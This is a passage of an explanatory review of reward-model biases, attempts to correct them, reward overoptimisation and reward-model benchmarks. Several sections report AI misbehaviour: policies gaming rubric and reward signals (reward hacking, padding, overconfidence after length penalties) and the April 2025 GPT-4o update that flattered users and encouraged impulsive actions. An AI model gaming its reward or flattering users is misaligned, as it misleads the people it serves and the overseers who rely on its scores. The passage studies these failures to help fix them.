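Fein and colleagues make this edit just before the final layer, where the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. If w is the list of weights, then

new reward = old reward − α(w · p)(p · h)

A response loses reward in proportion to how strongly it expresses the feature and how much the model rewards the feature's direction. If the model penalises the feature, w · p is negative and the response gains reward. The same procedure can therefore correct reward models with opposite biases. For DeBERTa, which favoured long responses, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalised padding, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to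 0.31.

Overall accuracy fell only slightly. Averaged over the five reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length probe, and to the same level when Fein and colleagues removed length, hedging and answer position together. Removing hedging alone did not lower accuracy. The researchers' statistical test only rules out a loss of more than five points, a generous margin, but the measured loss was below one point.

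Choosing the strength of the edit is harder. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. They measured the correlation between the label that earned the highest reward and whether the reward model had picked the correct answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The second model's preferences about confidence had evidently contained useful information. At half strength, the edit left that model's correlation at 0.35.

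In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) make narrower edits to a reward model's hidden state by using sparse autoencoders to split it into separate features. A language model wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown formatting (the markup for headings, lists and bold text) and one without. They ran both versions through the reward model and looked for features that were consistently more active for the formatted one. They selected the ten that best fit this pattern, most of which came from the model's early layers. One of them responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. To score a response, they set these ten features to zero, rebuilt the hidden state from the remaining features and ran the rest of the model.

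Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points when style favoured the incorrect answer and fell by 5.1 points when it favoured the correct one. When both answers had the same style, accuracy fell by 1.0 point.

Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary, because a simpler edit reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, not far from guessing. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states for formatted and plain text, then subtracted that same amount at each layer for every response, whether or not it contained formatting. A projection like that of Fein and colleagues removes only as much of the feature as is present in each response, so the failed edit is weak evidence against simple directions in general.

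Removing these features also works better for some reward models than for others. Sun and colleagues found the features in a Skywork model and then removed them from another model, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on the hardest pairs rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its accuracy on the easiest pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and its overall accuracy fell by 6.5 points.

Shinoda and colleagues propose a method called CIRM, which works on individual neurons. They calculate how strongly each neuron's activation correlates with five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the prompt. During scoring, they fix the most strongly correlated neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median activation, so that these neurons cannot make one response score higher than another.

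Shinoda and colleagues present this as debiasing without a trade-off, but the effects are so small that little loss would be expected. On RewardBench pairs in which the better response is shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%. Huang and colleagues' length correction raised it to 86.0%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs in which the better response is longer.

### A trade-off between easy and hard pairs

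Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, keep an existing set of preference pairs and change how much each one counts in training. They first train a nine-billion-parameter reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs in the usual way. They then sample many slightly altered versions of its parameters and record the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench. If the alterations that reduce the loss on a training pair also tend to reduce the loss on some part of RM-Bench, giving that pair more weight should improve the model there. Finally, they calculate the weights that should produce a chosen change and train a new model:

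weights = 1 + α χ⁺ d

Here χ is a table of the estimated effect of each training pair on each part of the benchmark, and χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which turns a desired change d into the smallest set of adjustments that should produce it. α sets the strength of these adjustments. For their main result, Wang and colleagues chose a d that raises the loss on easy pairs, where style favours the correct answer, and lowers it on hard pairs, where style favours the incorrect one. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those training pairs.

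Averaged over five training runs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

A lower score on easy pairs doesn't necessarily mean the reward model has become worse. If it originally got some of them right only because of their style, its accuracy on them should fall once it stops relying on style. Pairs with matching styles provide a rough standard for comparison, because a reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on all three kinds of pair.

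| Method and reward model | Style favours the correct answer | Same style | Style favours the incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
| SteerRM, average of six models | 88.1 → 83.0 | 74.2 → 73.1 | 46.2 → 53.5 |
| Length subtraction, GRM | 86.7 → 69.5 | 71.5 → 70.2 | 45.7 → 67.0 |
| Length subtraction, FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 |
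| CIRM, GRM | 86.7 → 86.2 | 71.5 → 71.9 | 45.7 → 47.6 |

By this standard, patterning removed much of the style bias without reversing it on average. But Wang and colleagues built the weights from losses on RM-Bench, so RM-Bench isn't an independent test of them. Accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0% on RewardBench 2, which they used only when choosing the target and its strength.

The average also does not show a sharp drop in accuracy in one category, harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is a full answer and the incorrect one is a refusal. When the full answer also had the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and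 reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. When the researchers reset the pairs' weights to 1 and trained again, accuracy recovered to 83.0% without falling on the hard pairs.

A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, avoided the collapse and raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points, but it lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. Estimating the effects of the training pairs took about 2,000 hours of computing on current high-end chips. The resulting weights worked almost as well for smaller and larger Gemma models, but added only 2.8 points on hard pairs for a Llama model.

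The trade-off can be avoided. Wang and colleagues reprint RM-Bench results for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. It scores 97.0% on easy pairs, 95.0% on pairs with matching styles and 86.5% on hard pairs, where its predecessor scored about 49%. This fits earlier evidence that a reward model relies less on style as it gets better at measuring quality. However, few developers can collect that much data, and the model still penalises padding and hedging in the tests by Fein and colleagues.

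### Prompts that need a long answer

The collapse on harmless requests is an example of a wider problem with correcting for length. Some prompts need long answers, and a correction that treats all prompts alike penalises those answers. Suppose someone asks for a detailed essay, and a reward model gives a complete essay 3.0 and a short outline 2.4. Suppose also that, across all prompts, responses as long as the essay average 2.6 and responses as long as the outline average 1.6. Subtracting these averages leaves the essay with 0.4 and the outline with 0.8. The outline now scores higher because most long responses in the batch answered other prompts.

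According to Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to make reward models rely less on length: balancing the lengths in the training data, and separating length from quality with two outputs, as ODIN does. Both methods reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer response.

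A developer who checked only the correlation would have counted both methods as successes. Bu and colleagues instead adjust how much length counts based on the context, which is closer to how PRISM's participants rated answers. This also requires the reward model to estimate how much detail a prompt calls for, which is part of judging quality.

### Why agreement with the user is harder to remove

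Fein and colleagues also tried to remove agreement with the user by deleting a direction from the model's hidden state. They could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or making something else worse. They conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as useful information.

The edit subtracts α(w · p)(p · h) from the reward, regardless of what made p · h large. For hedging, p comes from pairs of answers that differ only in a stock phrase, so little else is likely to lie along it. Agreement is harder to isolate because users are often right, which makes a response that matches a user's claim more likely to be correct. If the model represents "matches what the user said" and "probably correct" along overlapping directions, deleting one removes part of the other. The developer wants to remove the reward for agreement only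 when the user is wrong, but a single direction can't capture the combination of whether the response agrees and whether the user is wrong.

Giving sycophancy a separate term in the reward can make a model's reliance on it easier to detect and correct. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores responses on a written rubric and gives each item its own weight. The researchers fitted the weights to preferences that a Gemma model expressed when guided by Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could change it to a penalty.

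Language models trained with penalties of different sizes then rated the same piece of writing twice, once after the user had said they liked it and once after the user had said they disliked it. A larger penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models tested, including for types of writing left out of training. The result is promising, but a model can safely ignore whether a user likes a text, because that is weak evidence of its quality. Factual questions are harder because the user's suggestion may well be correct, and a model that ignores it loses useful information.

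## What happens when an assistant is trained on a biased or corrected reward?

A reward model's slight preference for a surface feature can become a near-certainty in the policy that developers train on it. When they maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the best possible policy has the form already derived for direct preference optimisation:

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

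For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

p(long) / p(short) = [p₀(long) / p₀(short)] · e^((r(long) − r(short))/β)

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. Suppose a long and a short response are equally good, the starting policy writes each half the time, and the long one gets 0.5 extra reward. With β at 0.5, the factor is e¹, or 2.7, and the trained policy writes the long response 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or 148, and it writes the long response 99.3% of the time.

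| β | Long response starts at 50%, gets 0.5 extra | Long response starts at 1%, gets 0.5 extra | Long response starts at 50%, loses 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.6% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.7% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 5% |

In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 0.5 means that 62% of raters would choose the long response. A policy trained with β at 1 would write it equally often. With a smaller β, the policy would write it more often than raters choose it, as happens with best-of-N.

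The last column shows the result when a developer tries to remove the bonus of 0.5 but subtracts 0.8. The remaining error is smaller than the original but, with β at 0.1, still almost eliminates long responses.

The formula gives the end point of training. Developers usually stop after a limited number of steps, so a real policy may move only part of the way toward it.

### When more training makes responses worse

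Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against those smaller models, and used the large model's score as the measure of true quality.

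The smaller models' scores kept rising, but true quality rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point, the gain in true quality followed these curves:

best-of-N: gain = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b · log d)

Here a reflects the early benefit of optimisation and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to better results. The drift penalty worked much like stopping early, because it did not produce better responses at a given distance from the starting model.

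The curves may understate the problem for surface features. If the large model and the smaller ones all favoured length, the experiment would have counted longer responses as better.

Similar patterns appear in newer systems. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each response against a rubric. The rubric score rose throughout training. But on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Three stronger models also checked the rubric items for which the trained model had just started to get credit. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

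With a more accurate checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training. This agrees with the earlier result that better reward models allow more optimisation before quality falls.

A developer who sees only the training reward can't tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how much less probable the policy makes those responses when the rubric is removed. In their four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the three stronger models scored the policy highest.

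*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that the training reward and an independent measure of quality diverge late in training. Its remedy leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the reward with a fixed template.

### Training on length alone

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models' scores closely tracked response length. When they replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, training still produced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over the starting policy.

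A language model judged the improvement, and such judges can favour long answers themselves. The longer answers may also have contained more useful information. The experiment shows that most of the measured gain did not require a reward model that could detect quality, but it does not show that the gain was worthless.

Training on a current reward model doesn't necessarily make responses much longer. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that penalise padding, and its average response grew only from 192 to 204 tokens. But the researchers cut responses off at 256 tokens during training, which left little room for growth.

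### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure in a deployed assistant was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

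OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

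A new signal can do this without any fault in the old one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.6 more than a flattering one, while user ratings give the flattering answer 1.0 more. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 1.0, or 0.28. With equal weights it trails by 0.2. If both answers start at 50% and β is 0.1, the change in weights reduces the honest answer's final share from 94% to 12%. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights.)

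OpenAI's account suggests that user feedback probably contributed to the shift, but doesn't establish that it was the sole or main cause. OpenAI wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment, said that each of the changes may have contributed, and added that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. It did not report testing the effect of removing each change separately. The first explanation is more definite, but the second deserves more weight because it is later and more detailed.

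The failure of OpenAI's checks is better documented. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update. User approval was a poor safeguard here because users can like a model for flattering them.

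### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

When developers correct for a bias toward one surface feature, the policy may exploit another instead, with no improvement in true quality. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on the reward

reward = Skywork-Llama-8B score − λ · (number of tokens)/100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

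They then had each policy answer 1,000 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and state the probability that each answer was right. They also tested each policy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and checked whether it abandoned correct answers when a user pushed back.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
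| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The strongest penalty shortened responses as intended, from 204 to 170 tokens. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while MMLU accuracy hardly changed. Training without a penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the drop in TriviaQA accuracy.

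Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to raise reward moved from length to confidence. This is plausible, since hedging takes extra words and Skywork-Llama-8B gives hedged answers much lower scores. But the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and a drop in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. The experiment doesn't show that optimizing for confidence caused this drop. A heavy length penalty might have made the policy's answers worse in some other way while leaving its confidence about the same.

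The strength of the penalty also matters. At λ = 4, responses returned to roughly their starting length, and the 95% interval for accuracy (0.47 to 0.57) overlapped with the interval without a penalty (0.53 to 0.58). The harm is clear only at λ = 8, which made responses shorter than they were before training. Both excessive correction and a shift towards confidence may have contributed to that harm.

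Another limitation is that the researchers trained the policies on general requests but measured confidence and accuracy on trivia. They did not compare the quality of the policies' answers to general requests. The experiment also used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. With four runs per setting, the interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can have serious side effects, but not that it usually will.

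Penalising length could in principle also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the prompt. When the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, the verdict was not reliably related to length. In the training experiment, the penalty also had no clear effect on how often policies gave in to pushback, though that is a different form of sycophancy.

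### Can a fixed test set detect substitution?

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality has changed and whether any spurious feature other than the target has changed.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
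|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The result can also depend on the data used to estimate the correction. A length correction estimated from human choices might succeed where one estimated from a language model's choices fails, even with the same reward model and starting policy.

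Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, as the standard benchmarks do. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the set includes the true quality of every response.

The proof uses an example in which each response has three numerical features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. The three features are independent in the test set.

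The developer might use this reward model with any of four starting policies. In each policy, the features follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, but the correlations between features differ from policy to policy. Confidence and quality are always uncorrelated.

With β at 1, training on the original reward raises average quality by 1 plus the correlation between length and quality, because rewarding length also changes whatever is correlated with length. Training on the corrected reward raises average quality by exactly 1, so the correction changes it by minus that correlation. The same reasoning applies to confidence.

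| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are the same. Only the starting policy differs, and the test set contains no information about it.

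In the "harmful substitution" row, confidence falls, so the policy exploits it less than before. Most people would hardly call that substitution, but the definition counts any change in another spurious feature, in either direction. This doesn't undermine the theorem. If the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 instead, confidence rises by 0.5, quality still falls by 0.1, and the test scores are still identical.

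The normal distributions and simple sums aren't a serious weakness either, since one example is enough to prove that a test can fail. Lamparth and colleagues also simulated a more complicated reward with a squared term and found all the predicted outcomes.

A more important assumption is that the test responses don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and the developer knows β and the true quality of each response, the developer can use the formula at the start of this section to predict the result. This means weighting each response by e^(r/β) and calculating the average quality before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception. This method works badly when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

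The theorem also doesn't establish how often test scores are misleading in practice. It proves that four starting policies with different outcomes exist, but the policies developers use may differ less. A fixed test can still provide useful evidence, but it can't guarantee that a correction worked for every policy.

### What to measure instead

A second theorem states that measuring the responses of both trained policies is enough to determine the outcome. The developer needs the change in average true quality and in each of the other spurious features. The theorem is almost true by definition, since these changes define the outcomes. They are hard to measure because true quality is what the reward model was supposed to estimate, and no list of spurious features is complete.

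Lamparth and colleagues still give sensible practical advice. They recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. If quality falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong, and if none does, it was probably removing something useful.

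They also recommend reporting the spread of the rewards. Halving every reward doesn't change the order of the responses, so pairwise accuracy stays the same, but it has the same effect on training as doubling β. In the example at the start, with β at 0.1, halving the rewards would reduce the long response's final share from 99.3% to 92%.

### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections with best-of-N on five reward models: Huang and colleagues' length calibration, which subtracts the average reward at each length, and Fein and colleagues' probe, which removes a direction from the model's hidden state.

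On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the calibration cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Those correlations pool responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-N chooses between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models all tended to give shorter responses higher rewards after calibration, and for three of them the correlation was larger in magnitude than before. On school mathematics problems, all five models tended to give longer responses higher rewards after calibration, and for the four newer ones the correlation was again larger in magnitude than before.

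The effects on quality were mixed. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval fell below the uncorrected level in two cases and rose in two others. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points in one case. These results show that a correlation near zero across all prompts can hide a strong bias within each prompt. They are not evidence that corrections generally fail, since the probe improved quality for four of the five reward models.

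Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these (by Huang and by Fein and colleagues) came from the re-tests. Another twelve reported that the resulting policy gave better responses but did not measure enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of the policy's responses. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, the feature that rose in the length-penalty experiment.

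The survey doesn't imply that all 30 methods failed. Most of them predate the standard it applies, and a method can work even if its developers didn't collect the evidence to prove it.

### Length growth under rubrics

Grading responses against a written rubric can still favor longer responses, even though the developer states what a good response should contain. Most rubric items give credit for including something, and a longer response has room to satisfy more of them.

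In the medical and science rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 90.2% of the weight was on items that reward including a fact, disclaimer or format, and only 8.6% was on items that check correctness or reward avoiding something undesirable. As training progressed, responses became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

The accurate checker did not prevent this. Three leading models judged the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The exact sizes are uncertain because the judges were language models and each setting had only one training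 run, but all three judges agreed on the direction.

Training can also make responses shorter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model rewarded only for its final answer wrote less and less until its responses had almost no reasoning. With a rubric for the reasoning but no length penalty, responses kept getting longer. Using both the rubric and the penalty kept length stable.

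Shortening responses doesn't necessarily make them better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes length as "the vehicle, not the cause" of the decline under rubric rewards. A variant with responses 42% shorter was no more appropriate to the user's request. A stronger drift penalty restored appropriateness, but only by preventing the policy from learning much. Reweighting the rubric items left the appropriateness score at 25.3, down from 54.1 before training. Training a model to imitate example answers from the same dataset raised the score to 66.3, so the examples weren't the problem.

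A more promising approach is to penalise unnecessary content directly. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for precision, which requires each part of a response to be necessary and factually correct. Responses became shorter while satisfying a similar share of the rubric. On medical questions, the trained policy's win rate against the original model rose from 10.6% with the ordinary rubric reward to 68.0% with the new one. Unlike a penalty on every token, this reward does not encourage the policy to omit caveats that the reader needs.

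## What do benchmark scores for reward models show?

The most direct way to test a reward model is to train an assistant on it, but this takes a lot of computation. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did this for 17 reward models in *RewardBench 2*, and each run took two days on 16 graphics processors. Their benchmark takes about eight minutes for a reward model with eight billion parameters, so developers usually choose reward models by benchmark score. A high score shows that a reward model usually ranks correct responses above incorrect ones on a fixed set of questions. It is weaker evidence of how the model does this, or of how good an assistant trained on its rewards will be.

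### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

The first widely used benchmark, AllenAI's *RewardBench* (2024), measures pairwise accuracy in chat, reasoning and safety. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts come from two existing tests of chat models, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Others pair working code with buggy code, or test whether a refusal is appropriate.

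Prompts from public tests can also appear in training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork removed 4,957 preference pairs from its training set because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The revised set has about 80,000 pairs. RewardBench had also become too easy to separate the best models, one of which, INF-ORM-70B, had a reported score of 95.0%.

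For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked them for overlap with twenty common evaluations. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five of them, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is correct, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Subset | What the reward model has to recognise |
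|---|---|
| Factuality | The response without factual errors |
| Precise IF | The response that follows an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | The correct solution |
| Safety | The response that declines an inappropriate request |
| Focus | The response that answers the question the person asked |
| Ties | All the correct answers to a question that has several, such as naming a colour of the rainbow |

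In the Ties subset, the reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one. It also gets credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The final score is the plain average of the six subsets.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. Memorisation of the old prompts could explain some of the drop, but so could the new format, in which each question contains three comparisons. INF-ORM-70B, for example, fell from 95.0% to 76.5%. A model that gets 5% of comparisons wrong would fail at most 15% of the new questions if they were equally difficult, so it would still score at least 85%. The format can therefore explain up to 10 of the 18.5 points, and the rest must come from harder or less familiar questions.

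Malik and colleagues' own reward models give another reason to doubt that memorisation explains most of the drop. They trained six models on a general collection of 270,000 preference pairs, without tuning them for RewardBench 2, and these also scored between 18 and 27 points lower on the new benchmark. There is still some sign that other developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark, since scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for their models than for Malik and colleagues' own.

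The highest score in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026) is 85.0%, for a language model that judges responses with the help of packaged evaluation instructions. Skywork-Llama-8B, the best model in Malik and colleagues' results a year earlier, scores 84.1%. Small differences in published scores may not mean much, because researchers don't all run the same test. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties part.

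Rankings also depend on the benchmark. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B scores more than nine points higher than a three-billion-parameter model from the same series. But on *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests long responses, the smaller model scores higher, 74.9% compared with 71.5%.

### How RM-Bench separates correctness from style

RewardBench 2 does not control the style of its responses, but *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does. In one of its examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the statement false but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false statement raised its reward to 4.66, higher than the correct statement's.

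The benchmark covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so a reward model can't score well just by recognising the style of a stronger language model. For chat, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled responses repeatedly and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

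GPT-4o then rewrote each response in plainer styles, which gave three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one produces nine comparisons per prompt.

| Correct response | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
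| Detailed with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

A reward model that favours elaborate responses is more accurate on easy pairs than on hard ones, and one that penalises them is more accurate on hard pairs.

| Reward model tested in 2024 | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
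| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The first three averages are almost the same, but the first model depends much more on style than the third. SOLAR has the opposite bias. The first Skywork model can often recognise correct answers, since it found 74.7% of them when the styles matched. But its accuracy on hard pairs was 46.6%, which is below chance, so style outweighed correctness in more than half of the conflicts. In mathematics, its accuracy on hard pairs was only 28.4%.

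Results on RM-Bench have since improved a great deal. The newer Skywork-Llama-8B averages 92.8%, with a gap of only about 10 points between easy and hard pairs. But INF-ORM-70B averages 75.4%, even though it scores 95.0% on RewardBench.

A small gap shows only that a reward model is robust to the styles in the test. When Sun and colleagues added minor politeness markers to the incorrect responses in a set of pairs, the older Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. Even within RM-Bench, the styles don't match perfectly. In the chat pairs, the incorrect detailed responses average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so a model that scores shorter responses higher has a slight advantage even on the normal pairs.

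### Surface features that give away the answer

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for surface features that distinguish chosen from rejected responses in RewardBench 2. A language model proposed features and wrote each as a test that a program can run, such as whether a response has more than 300 words. The researchers tested each feature separately in each subset and kept those whose link to the label was statistically significant and also appeared in a second part of the data.

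The odds ratio in the table divides the odds of the label among responses with the feature by the odds among responses without it.

| Subset | Features found | Example | Goes with | Odds ratio | Skywork-Llama-8B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 | 98.4% |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic language | chosen | 25.5 | 96.7% |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown headings | chosen | 2.8 | 84.6% |
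| Ties | 195 | Names of Harry Potter houses | chosen | 3.6 | 81.2% |
| Math | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 | 77.6% |
| Precise IF | 0 | None | – | – | 66.3% |

In Focus, 82% of responses with more than 300 words are rejected. This is only a little above the 75% expected by chance, because three of every four responses are incorrect. Short length is a better predictor, since an odds ratio of 6.4 implies that about 58% of the shorter responses are chosen, compared with 25% by chance. Having more than three bullet points is almost as strong a sign of rejection as having more than 300 words.

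The pattern probably comes from how Malik and colleagues made the incorrect responses. A language model slightly rewrote each person's question, and other models answered the rewritten version. For example, one person asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, but the incorrect responses discuss its effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. The rewritten questions may have led to longer and more structured answers.

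Ravuru and Srivastava describe these features as known reward-model biases, but they didn't test any reward models. In Focus, the familiar bias towards long responses would lower a reward model's score, while a bias against them would raise it. Skywork-Llama-8B penalises padding, which may have contributed to its 98.4%, though nobody has tested this.

For Precise IF, none of the 95 candidate features passed. Ravuru and Srivastava can't tell whether the subset has no such features or has some that their method can't express. It may have few because all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, which removes differences in style between models. The subset also has only 160 prompts, so weak patterns would be hard to detect.

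### Flaw or part of the task?

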